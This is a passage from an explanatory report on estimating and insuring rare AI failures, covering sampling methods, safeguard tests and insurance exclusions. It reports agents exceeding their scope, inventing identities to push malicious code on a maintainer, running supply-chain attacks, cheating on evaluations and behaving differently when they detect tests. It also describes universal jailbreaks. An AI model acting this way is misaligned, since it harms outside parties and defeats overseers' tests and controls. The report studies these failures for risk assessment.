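2. They made small random changes to those prompts, keeping only changes whose answers were still at least that long, until they again had 1,000 prompts.
3. They kept the top tenth again, which raised the bar to 1,719 tokens, and repeated the process to reach 8,118.
4. In the last group, about a third of the answers reached the target of 20,000 tokens.

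Each time they kept a tenth of the prompts, they had reached an event with a probability of about 1 in 10, given the previous one. The estimate is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about 1 in 3,000. The experiment took 3,700 requests. An ordinary sample of that size would contain only about one such answer, which is too few for a useful estimate. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the result was about 1 in 76.

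Eshra and colleagues needed only the models' replies, so they could test commercial models. But they measured only excessively long replies and, on ten open models, endless repetition. These failures waste money and computing time, and a company might insure against the cost, but they are far from catastrophic. The average estimates agreed well with ordinary sampling in four comparisons, but the researchers do not claim their estimates are accurate at much lower probabilities.

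The random prompts are also unlike anything a customer would write. A program turns random numbers into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a separate small model. Using a different small model can change the result by up to a factor of 100. For one NVIDIA model, the chance of an overlong answer was 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.9% with prompts built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues describe their figures as a common yardstick for comparing models, not as estimates of how often customers will see the problem.

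Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the model's internal states. Like Wu and Hilton, they target a particular token that the model rarely ranks first. At each stage they keep the states in which that token comes closest to ranking first, vary them slightly, and raise the threshold. This avoids searching through text, where a small change of wording can have an unpredictable effect.

They tested the method on models with one to four layers, which are tiny by current standards, and on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The reference figures came from Wu and Hilton, who had run the models more than four billion times. A one-in-a-billion token would have come up only about four times in those runs, so its reference figure could easily be off by half.

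Among the older methods, importance sampling over input texts often found no text that produced the token, and so gave an estimate of zero. Another of Wu and Hilton's methods divides each internal state into two parts and recombines the parts as if they were independent, which makes a million artificial states out of 1,000 real ones. It tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

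The best-scoring method depended on how heavily Parulekar and Liu penalised estimates that were too low. When they treated high and low errors alike, splitting scored best or roughly tied. When they penalised low estimates severely, the method that overestimates scored best. A regulator worried about a catastrophe might therefore prefer that method, but an insurer who used it for every risk would charge more than competitors. Parulekar and Liu caution that some of the internal states they reach may not correspond to any real text, and that their estimates are not a safety certificate.

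### Who could run these experiments

| Method | Where the randomness lies | Models tested | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Answers | Five open models | Thousands of answers per request |
| Extreme value forecasts (Jones and colleagues) | Requests and answers | Claude 3 and 3.5 models | Many answers, or the model's token probabilities |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Answers | Five open models | The model's weights |
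| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Answers | Two small models | The model's weights, and computing power to train a copy |
| Splitting in internal states (Parulekar and Liu) | Requests | One to four layers | The model's weights |
| Splitting from outside (Eshra and colleagues) | Requests | Ten open models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ordinary paid access |

An outside insurer or regulator could run repeated sampling, the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, and splitting. For a forecast, collecting 100 answers to each of 1,000 requests would mean buying 100,000 answers, which an insurer could afford. But with only 100 answers per request, elicitation probabilities well below 1 in 100 would often be estimated as zero, so the tester would have to sample the requests that seem most likely to produce the failure much more.

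The methods that estimate the lowest probabilities need the weights, the numbers that make up the model. An insurer can download the weights if its customer uses an open model. If the model is closed, the developer would have to run the test or give someone else access to the weights. A regulator might require this by law, and an insurer might make it a condition of cover.

Testers who pay for access to a model may also have their prompts blocked. In the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, although they were only random strings. An outside tester who sent thousands of requests about weapons would probably be blocked far more often, and so needs the developer's permission. The tester must also decide whether to measure the model alone or with its filters. An insurer mostly cares about the filtered version, because that is what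 the customer uses.

### When the judge makes more mistakes than the model

All these methods require a rule for deciding whether an answer counts as a failure. A simple program can count tokens without error. To recognise harmful advice, testers usually rely on another language model, and its mistakes can be far more common than the failure. If the true failure rate is p, and the judge catches a share s of failures but wrongly flags a share f of acceptable answers, the share of all answers it flags is

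s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the model fails once in a million answers, and the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 1,000. Out of a million answers, the judge will flag about 1,001, only one of which will be a real failure. A tester who trusts the judge will report a failure rate about a thousand times too high.

Importance sampling doesn't solve this problem, because the formula counts every answer the judge flags, including false alarms. If the altered copy gives acceptable answers half the time, each acceptable answer has a weight of about two. One false alarm in 1,000 answers then adds 0.002 to the estimate, which is 2,000 times the true rate in this example.

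Repeated sampling gives a judge many chances to make a mistake. Even if a model never answered harmfully, a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 7,400 would flag at least one answer for 74% of requests after 10,000 attempts at each. False alarms are unlikely to explain all of Llama-3.1-8B's result, however, because the same judge flagged Olmo-3-7B at least once on only 18% of the requests. If the judge is about equally reliable on both models, false alarms affected no more than about 18% of the requests sent to Llama.

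The results also depend on what the judge counts as harmful. Angell and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. One answer that scored exactly 0.75 warned that making a fake passport is illegal, then gave general steps for making one. It is unclear whether those steps would help a forger, and an insurer would want to know before treating the answer as a potential claim.

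People can check the flagged answers, starting with those that have the largest weights because they contribute most to the estimate. Failures that the judge missed are much harder to find. If a judge misses half of all failures and the true rate is one in a million, a person would have to read about two million unflagged answers to find one missed failure. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable model with harmful aims could behave badly in ways that the judge doesn't detect.

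### Small changes in wording

Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. The rewordings mostly kept the meaning but often changed the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability was about 1 in 8 million, but for one rewording it was 28%.

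The 28% is the highest of 25 estimates, so chance may have inflated it a little. But Angell and colleagues also sampled ordinary answers to the rewordings with the highest estimates, and soon got harmful ones. If users chose each of the 26 wordings equally often, the overall probability of a harmful answer would be at least 1%, about 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording. An accurate estimate for one wording can therefore be almost useless for predicting what happens in public use.

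A tester can instead measure many wordings and forecast from the whole set, as Jones and colleagues do. Angell and colleagues tried this on their 7,725 rewordings, using 30% of them to predict how likely the rest were to include a request with a high elicitation probability. The predictions were good. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request would almost always have appeared in both parts, which makes prediction easier than it is for an entirely new request.

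### Longer tasks and larger harms

Experimenters have to define a failure before they can measure it, so their estimates leave out any kind of failure they haven't listed.

Long tasks make importance sampling much harder. An answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If each ratio were off by 1% in the same direction, the weight would be off by a factor of 1.6 for a 50-token text and about 21,000 for a 1,000-token text. An agent repairing software may write many thousands of tokens, and what it does next depends on how programs and people respond. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, but it requires a simulated user, and they haven't tested it. They also left out models that reason at length before answering.

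Researchers ran only the easier tests on the most capable models in these experiments. Eshra and colleagues measured the length of GPT-5.4's answers, not whether they were dangerous. Jones and colleagues studied harmful information, but in Claude models from 2024. Nobody has yet shown that a method can accurately estimate a one-in-a-billion chance that a leading agent will do something destructive during a long task. Such an agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

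An accurate probability of a harmful answer isn't the probability of a catastrophe. One of the sentences that Jones and colleagues used describes how two household products make chlorine gas. Safety leaflets warn about this danger, so a reader who learns of it from a chatbot gains very little. For an answer to lead to a serious weapon, it would have to be correct and hard to find elsewhere, and the reader would need the intention, materials and skill to use it.

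Importance sampling could help estimate how many harmful answers a model gives in a year. As with near misses, someone would still have to judge how likely each answer is to lead to a catastrophe.

The gap is smaller when the model's action directly causes the loss. If an agent deletes a customer's database, no criminal has to do anything further, and an insurer can approximate the claim frequency by multiplying the probability of the action by the number of tasks. A backup or an approval step might still prevent the loss, so the insurer also needs to know how often those safeguards fail.

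## Testing whether safeguards hold

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety crashes new cars and rates how well they protect a dummy in the driver's seat. In one test, a car hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour with 40% of its front. The testers don't need to know how often drivers crash this way, because they cause the crash themselves and measure the result.

Testers can do the same with AI. They make something go wrong on purpose and see whether the safeguards stop it. The expected yearly loss from a failure is roughly

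(triggers per year) × (chance that every safeguard fails) × (loss if they all fail)

Staged failures provide evidence about the middle term, which is often much easier to measure than the rate of disasters because a single safeguard fails far more often than all of them fail together. If a safeguard catches all 300 staged errors in a test, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. An insurer still needs separate evidence for the other two terms.

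The Institute has also compared its ratings with records of real accidents. Drivers of cars with the best rating in the test above were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the worst. Nobody has enough insurance claims involving AI to check AI safety tests in this way.

### Ways to stage a failure

The company whose AI agent pays its suppliers could test its safeguards in five ways.

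| Test | What the company does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Hires attackers to trick the agent into paying a thief | Which weaknesses skilled people find, and how long they need |
| Bounty programme | Pays any outsider who can do the same | Whether a larger and more varied group finds more |
| Fault injection, or chaos testing | Corrupts the supplier file or delays the monitor's alerts | Whether the other safeguards make up for a broken part |
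| Simulated environment | Lets the agent work for a mock company with a fake bank | What the agent does during a long task |
| Drill | Raises an unannounced alarm and asks staff to stop the agent | How long people take to notice and act |

The effort red teams and bounty hunters need to break a safeguard for the first time is more informative than the share of their attempts that succeed. That share isn't a reliable failure rate, because an attacker who finds one attack that works in 1,000 attempts can repeat it in all of the next 1,000, and anyone who hears about it can use it too.

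Netflix popularized fault injection with Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shut down the company's own servers during working hours, when engineers could respond. The payment company would be wiser to inject faults into a copy of its system that holds no real money.

Simulated environments most closely resemble an agent's ordinary work. OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model in realistic browsing and office settings, and found it significantly less likely than the older GPT-5.6 Sol to take actions such as unauthorised transactions. That comparison would help a customer choose between the models, but an insurer would need to know how often each one takes such actions.

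Drills matter because people often react badly to a failure they have never practised for. When Knight Capital's trading software went wrong in 2012, staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and they made the losses worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working. According to California, OpenAI let an escaped agent keep running for two hours. In that time, a payment agent making 1,000 payments a minute would make 120,000. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to practise responding to incidents and to make sure they can isolate compromised systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AI developers have published very little about how such drills went.

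### Published safeguard trials

The most detailed public trials concern universal jailbreaks, which are general methods for getting around a model's safety rules. Anthropic has published several for its classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. In an early trial, it offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use one jailbreak to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded. But the classifiers refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power, so Anthropic revised them and invited the public to attack the new version in February 2025.

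| Trial of Anthropic's classifiers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Revised version, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats | Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
| Next generation, January 2026 | About 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | One serious weakness |

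The prototype may have been no stronger than the revised version that failed. If one participant in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, there is a 58% chance that none of 183 will, so the results don't show that the revision weakened the system.

A month after Anthropic published the third trial, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated technique that creates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic's classifiers were among its targets. The technique triggers many alarms as it searches, so a developer is more likely to stop it by monitoring each account over time than by judging each message separately. The earlier trials could not have shown how well the classifiers would resist this technique because it didn't exist yet.

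The time AISI's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI still found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. A few hours of expert work would deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded criminal group, so whether the improvement matters depends on who is attacking.

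In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two weaknesses and at first thought attackers could not use either. After further analysis, CAISI built an attack that worked about half the time and could have let an intruder impersonate the user on other websites.

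### The UK institute's tests of 2026

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI had been giving agents a hacking challenge inside simulated networks, and had run it 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

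AISI had given the agents live internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. Customers don't use the models under these conditions, so the rate of 10 in 122, or about 8%, isn't a reliable estimate for ordinary use.

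The runs also influenced one another, as later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them. A model that took no such actions in nine runs could still take them in up to 28% of runs, at 95% confidence.

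The incident was also an unplanned test of AISI's own safeguards. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed them. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. A drill that started with the alarm would have measured how quickly staff responded, but not the three-day delay in detection.

AISI then built a version of the problem in which nothing was real. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, describe the method:

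1. A language model wrote 100 scenarios, using guidance on which situations tend to provoke unsanctioned attacks.
2. Most scenarios began with notes from a long hacking challenge in which every earlier attempt had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident.
3. The model under test took up the challenge, while another AI model played the computers, websites and people it dealt with.
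4. Each scenario ran five times, for up to 200 turns, with the cyber classifiers off.

A supply-chain attack hides malicious code in software that other people use to build their own. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra delivered such code in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. These figures cover only the last stage of an attack. The share of runs with any out-of-scope action was higher, because creating a fake identity was also out of scope. Some runs used up their budget before they could get further.

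To turn 29.2% into a deployment rate, an insurer would need to know how often customers' tasks resemble these scenarios. Nobody has published that figure or the share of attempts that Astra's classifiers block, so the values used here for both are invented. If 1 task in 10,000 resembled these scenarios, Astra would attempt such an attack about once in 34,000 tasks. If its classifiers then blocked 99% of attempts, about one task in 3.4 million would lead to an attack.

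The choice of scenarios can reverse the ranking of two models, even when each test's result is correct for its own scenarios. In OpenAI's test, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. An insurer who had only that result would charge more for Sol, whereas an insurer who had only AISI's would charge more for Astra.

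Souly and colleagues also tested a safeguard that added one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks from Astra, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Asking for permission worked badly as a safeguard. Astra asked in 82% of runs in those scenarios and always received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it treated as permission in 44% of runs. A company that makes its agent ask before a large payment should therefore test what happens when no person answers.

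A follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), found that most of the models it tested sometimes carried out such attacks in simulation, Mythos 5 most often. When models did not complete an attack, some had reasoned that it would be harmful or out of scope, while others had run into practical obstacles. Failures due to practical obstacles are less reassuring, because a more capable model might overcome them.

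AISI has also tested the defences of a whole network. Its hardest simulation, Zero Energy, imitates a company with well-protected computers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The newest model typically needed 15.4 hours and $168. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the network gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. No security staff were monitoring the network, so the test measured how well it kept intruders out but not whether staff would have caught them in those 15 hours.

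### One cause, three failures

Suppose ten errors a year reach the payment company's safeguards, and the transaction limit, the anomaly monitor and the human reviewer each miss 1 error in 100. If they miss errors independently, the probability that all three miss a given error is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million. The company would have a loss once every 100,000 years on average.

Now suppose that 1 trigger in 1,000 defeats all three safeguards for the same reason. For example, a thief might steal an administrator's password, raise the limit, silence the monitor and mark the payments as reviewed. With ten triggers a year, the company would have a loss about once in 100 years. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If λ is the number of triggers a year, c is the share that defeats every safeguard, and q is the chance that one safeguard misses any other trigger, the yearly rate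 of losses is

λ × [c + (1 − c) × q³]

In this example, c accounts for more than 99.9% of the total, so making every safeguard ten times better at catching other errors would hardly change the result. Adding a fourth safeguard that the same administrator controls would hardly change it either.

These numbers are based on the assumption that each safeguard misses 10 errors in 1,000 and that the safeguards share one of those ten misses. This overlap is not extreme, since nuclear engineers without better data have often assumed that about a tenth of the failures of duplicate pumps and valves have a common cause.

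Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the problem, because each would still miss 1 error in 100. A better test gives the monitor only the errors that the limit missed, and the reviewer only those that both missed.

| | Independent misses | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Errors sent to the limit | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Missed by the limit | 100 | 100 |
| Also missed by the monitor | 1 | 11 |
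| Also missed by the reviewer | 0.01 | 10 |

The difference is already clear at the monitor. The test also takes little human effort, since software can generate the 10,000 errors and the reviewer has to look at only a few.

It works only if the errors include the shared cause. Ten thousand misread invoices would never reveal the danger of a stolen password. So engineers should also list everything the safeguards have in common and break each item on purpose:

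- **Data:** Put a wrong account number in the supplier file and see whether any safeguard notices.
- **Model:** If the agent and the monitor use the same AI model, show both of them the same deceptive invoice.
- **Access:** Give a tester one administrator's account and count how many safeguards the tester can switch off.
- **Hosting:** Disconnect the cloud service that runs the monitor and see whether payments stop or continue unwatched.
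- **People:** Hold a drill on the busiest day of the month, when one tired employee may be handling both the alerts and the reviews.

Engineers can then remove the dependence, for example by having a different person control the limit, and repeat the test. They would need about 30,000 representative triggers without a loss to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 trigger in 10,000 defeats every safeguard. They could collect a representative sample of invoices, but not of stolen passwords, because nobody knows how to sample thieves representatively.

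### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that many of its diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and lowered emissions during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust gases during ordinary driving.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could produce the same effect without anyone having programmed it. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only 300 of every 3,000 tests are then informative. If all 3,000 pass without a failure, the rule of three puts the model's failure rate below 1 in 100, rather than the 1 in 1,000 it would give if every test were informative. If the model recognises every test, further testing provides no information about its failure rate.

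Current models look for signs of a test. Souly and colleagues found that Astra often considered whether parts of its environment were simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its isolated test systems had identified the organisation by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed some of its recent research activity, even though AISI had tried to prevent this.

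Awareness can also make a model look worse. Astra sometimes justified an attack by arguing that the target was simulated, and might have held back if it had been sure that the target was real. But its stated reasons may not be its true ones. It once called a 64-character string fake, claiming that it had only 63 characters. Astra also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. Souly and colleagues conclude that awareness may explain part of the behaviour, but they can't tell how much.

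A model can also get a good score by cheating. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI found every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking challenges, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. AISI has people read the transcripts to keep cheating from inflating its published results.

Testers can make simulations more realistic, as Souly and colleagues did after their early versions were too easy to recognise as tests. They can also compare test results with monitored behaviour in real use, which is how researchers caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests. For safeguards outside the model, testers can avoid most of the problem of agents behaving differently during tests by assuming the agent will misbehave. A tester tells the agent to steal money, or takes its place, and checks whether the safeguards stop the payments. A transaction limit works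 the same way whether or not the agent detects the test. A monitor that is itself an AI model is harder to judge, because it might also behave differently during a test.

### How a passed test can mislead

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a test in which only the front corner of a car hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 luxury cars it tested got one of the two best ratings, though most had been top performers in the older test. Manufacturers then strengthened their designs. Four years later, the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that protected the driver well, and only one protected the passenger equally well. Several carmakers had strengthened only the driver's side, which was the side the institute had been testing.

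AI developers could do the same with a fixed set of scenarios, even without meaning to. Testers can reduce the problem by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them often. They can also learn from real incidents, as AISI did when it based its simulated attacks on real ones from July. According to Help Net Security, AISI considers it an urgent and unsolved problem to find failures that have never occurred in earlier models. The methods for listing hazards can suggest some of these failures, and limiting what the agent is able to do gives some protection against the rest.

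A test result can also become outdated even when nobody has changed the safeguard. Zero Energy kept out GPT-5.6 Sol but not the newer models. An insurer who relied on the Sol test would have thought the network much safer than it was. When developers change something, they can repeat earlier attacks, as OpenAI did when it tested Astra with jailbreaks from previous tests. This catches old weaknesses that have returned, but developers need new attacks to find new ones.

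Some problems appear only after a system has been running for a while. The Institute for Security and Technology reports in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model a 24-hour review before wider use inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour emerged later, during monitored use. The institute recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them in operation and requiring fresh approval at intervals.

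Testers may also go easy on the companies that pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

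Nobody has run a similar experiment with AI testers. Anthropic published the successful attacks on its own classifiers, but outsiders can't know how many trials a developer has kept private. Developers could register a trial before it starts and promise to publish the result, as medical researchers do. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers set up a research body for AI agents, like the one that crash-tests cars, so that its income would not depend on developers.

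### Tests that cause harm

The 1986 Chernobyl accident began during a safety test. Operators had disabled several protective systems to test whether a slowing turbine could run the cooling pumps during a power failure.

AI testers also switch off safeguards to see what a model can do, and then rely on isolating the model to protect everyone else. In several tests in 2026, the isolation was missing or faulty. In one, OpenAI's testing partner Irregular gave models internet access by mistake, and they hacked a real website that had the same name as the test's invented company (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). In four incidents at Anthropic, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was online.

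Evaluation awareness is also dangerous because a model that wrongly believes it is being tested may attack a real system. Testers therefore have to control what an agent can access rather than rely on what they have told it. After its own incident, AISI said it would require a specific reason for any internet access, monitor tests while they run, and check that every task has a permitted solution.

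Stricter isolation can make a test less realistic. Souly and colleagues harmed nobody because they simulated everything, but the simulation contained mistakes that Astra could treat as evidence that the setting was fake. A tester could run thousands of attacks in a sealed simulation, then repeat a few in a realistic copy of the company's network, with a short list of permitted connections and a person ready to cut them. If the agent behaves very differently in the copy, the simulated runs are a poor guide to how it will behave once deployed.

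## How insurers and regulators act on the evidence

Suppose an insurer is thinking of covering the firms that build their products on the same AI model. It has no claims to study, so it writes three scenarios and estimates how often each would happen and how much each would cost.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent fails badly at one large customer | 1 in 20 | $50 million | $2.5 million |
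| A common tool fails at many customers | 1 in 100 | $500 million | $5 million |
| The shared model fails everywhere | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $10 million |

The expected annual loss is $17.5 million, and more than half of it comes from the scenario with the weakest evidence. If the model failure happens once in 100 years, the expected annual loss is $107.5 million. An insurer that had based its premiums on the lower figure would still have a 74% chance of going 30 years without a model failure to reveal the mistake.

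The insurer also has to hold enough capital to pay claims in a bad year. European rules require enough to cover the loss expected once in 200 years. If these three scenarios were its only risks, the insurer would need about $500 million on the first estimate and $10 billion on the second. If investors wanted a 10% return on that capital, it would cost the insurer $50 million or $1 billion a year.

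More expert opinions are unlikely to settle which estimate is right, so insurers usually change what they cover instead of refining the price.

| What the insurer does | Expected loss if the model fails once in 1,000 years | Expected loss if it fails once in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Covers everything | $17.5 million | $107.5 million |
| Pays at most $50 million a year | $3.05 million | $3.5 million |
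| Excludes failures of the shared model | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Requires staged updates that keep the worst loss to $1 billion | $8.5 million | $17.5 million |

If an insurer limits or excludes coverage for a loss, a tenfold error in the loss's estimated probability hardly matters to the insurer. But customers then bear the rest of the loss, and the total stays the same. Releasing updates in stages reduces the total, provided that someone notices the fault while only a few customers have the new version.

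### A price for ordinary failures

Insurers can set a more meaningful price for smaller and more frequent failures. Trout and colleagues propose this formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. The next three adjust it for the system's design and safeguards, the customer's industry, and the risk of many customers having losses at once. Suppose an agent makes a $20,000 mistake once in 100,000 tasks and does a million tasks a year. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. An underwriter might multiply this by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.3 for working in finance, and 1.2 for the risk of simultaneous losses. If profit is 20% of the premium, the premium is $312,000 before adding the insurer's expenses.

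Trout and colleagues would estimate the probability of failure by testing the agent on realistic tasks, and use red teaming to find out how severe a failure could be. To measure exposure, model providers could report how much a customer uses the model, much as a device in a van reports its mileage. Test results also describe the current system, while old claims may reflect earlier versions.

Under the formula, an error in the test result causes a proportional error in the premium. If the test makes failures look ten times rarer than they are, the premium is a tenth of what it should be. By contrast, cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' reports. Adjustments this small can reward the safer of two customers even when the insurer is unsure how safe either is.

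### Silent cover and exclusions

Most insurance for AI failures is "silent cover", meaning that the policy does not mention AI. Neither the insurer nor the policyholder can be sure what such a policy covers until there is a claim. According to CSIS, a review with input from about 700 security chiefs after the July attack on Hugging Face advised companies to check how their policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover damage by a rogue AI agent.

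American insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced three exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. CSIS, citing The Information, reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions and that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April. In July the office's parent company confirmed that it was working on exclusions for AI agents.

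The 80% figure measures how many requests were approved, so it doesn't tell us how many businesses have lost cover. AIG, for example, obtained permission but said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. CSIS notes that no national record exists of what businesses can still insure, and recommends that state regulators compile one from filings they already hold.

CSIS also cites a Geneva Association table that compares 14 AI risks with eight types of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count overstates the gap in coverage, because each type of policy is meant to cover only a few kinds of loss. A product liability policy would not normally pay for discrimination in hiring, whether or not AI was involved.

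The wording of an exclusion can matter more than the number of insurers that adopt one. W.R. Berkley's version bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A customer could therefore lose cover because a plaintiff alleged that it used AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

Trout and colleagues prefer a narrower exclusion for losses caused by the foundation model, since these could hit many customers at once. To apply it, a claims adjuster would have to determine whether the model or the customer's own setup caused the loss. The adjuster could send the same request to the model without the customer's software, but a model that fails once in 10,000 attempts will probably not repeat its mistake. Without detailed logs, the insurer and the customer may argue about the cause in court.

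Insurers and policyholders may disagree about whether related mistakes count as one loss or several. Suppose one bad dataset leads an agent to give 300 clients wrong advice, costing each $100,000. The policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $5 million limit, both applied to each loss, and no yearly limit. If the mistakes count as one loss, the insurer pays $5 million. If they count as 300, it pays $15 million. Insurers and the leaseholders of the World Trade Center had a similar dispute over whether the attacks of September 2001 were one event or two.

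### Policies that name AI

Some insurers now sell affirmative cover, which specifies the AI failures insured and what the policy will pay. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. It agrees on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the system misses it. Armilla AI covers losses from invented facts and poor performance up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million.

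A $50 million limit would cover the first of the three scenarios in full, but only a tenth of the second and 0.5% of the third. Some policies also exclude the customers who most need them. For example, an extension that AXA XL introduced in 2024 covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

Those companies may not be able to recover much from the model's developer either. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a firm that paid $100,000 and lost $5 million could recover at most $100,000. Developers make an exception for some intellectual property claims. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance cover for new AI risks.

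The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think these worries are exaggerated. According to CSIS, they argue that insurers already pay some AI claims under existing policies and that a dedicated market will develop, as one did for cyberattacks. Their argument is plausible for ordinary failures but less convincing for the $10 billion scenario, because insurers could learn little about its probability from a longer record of small claims.

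Regulators could at least make insurers state whether each policy covers or excludes losses caused by AI, as Trout and colleagues want. Lloyd's began telling its insurers to do this for cyberattacks in 2019. Customers who had no cover for AI would then find out before a loss.

### AIUC-1

AIUC insures agents that meet its own standard, AIUC-1. To get a certificate, a company must have certain safeguards and pass tests by an outside evaluator, which repeats them every three months. The safeguards against invented facts include filters that check whether an answer's sources support it. AIUC also revises the standard every three months.

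Other standards require less specific proof. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires companies to test reliability but does not set a passing score or mention invented facts. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework covers this problem and recommends safeguards, but it is voluntary. An underwriter can learn more about a particular agent from an AIUC-1 certificate. But AIUC-1 does not cover the companies that supply the underlying model or cloud service, so it is of little use for judging the risk that the model fails everywhere it is used.

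AIUC has a financial interest in this advice. Trout works there, as do three of his co-authors on the report that urges insurers to reward certification and use test scores in pricing. The report discloses the conflict where it compares the standards, but it lists three AIUC employees there and four in its author list. CSIS has a similar conflict because its sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, developed the system of licensed private verifiers that CSIS recommends.

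The advice could be right despite these conflicts, but it needs independent evidence. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to learn from their first rounds of audits which safeguards reduce losses and which tests predict claims. Until they do, a certificate shows that an agent passed the tests, but nobody can say how much it should lower the agent's premium.

### What the law requires

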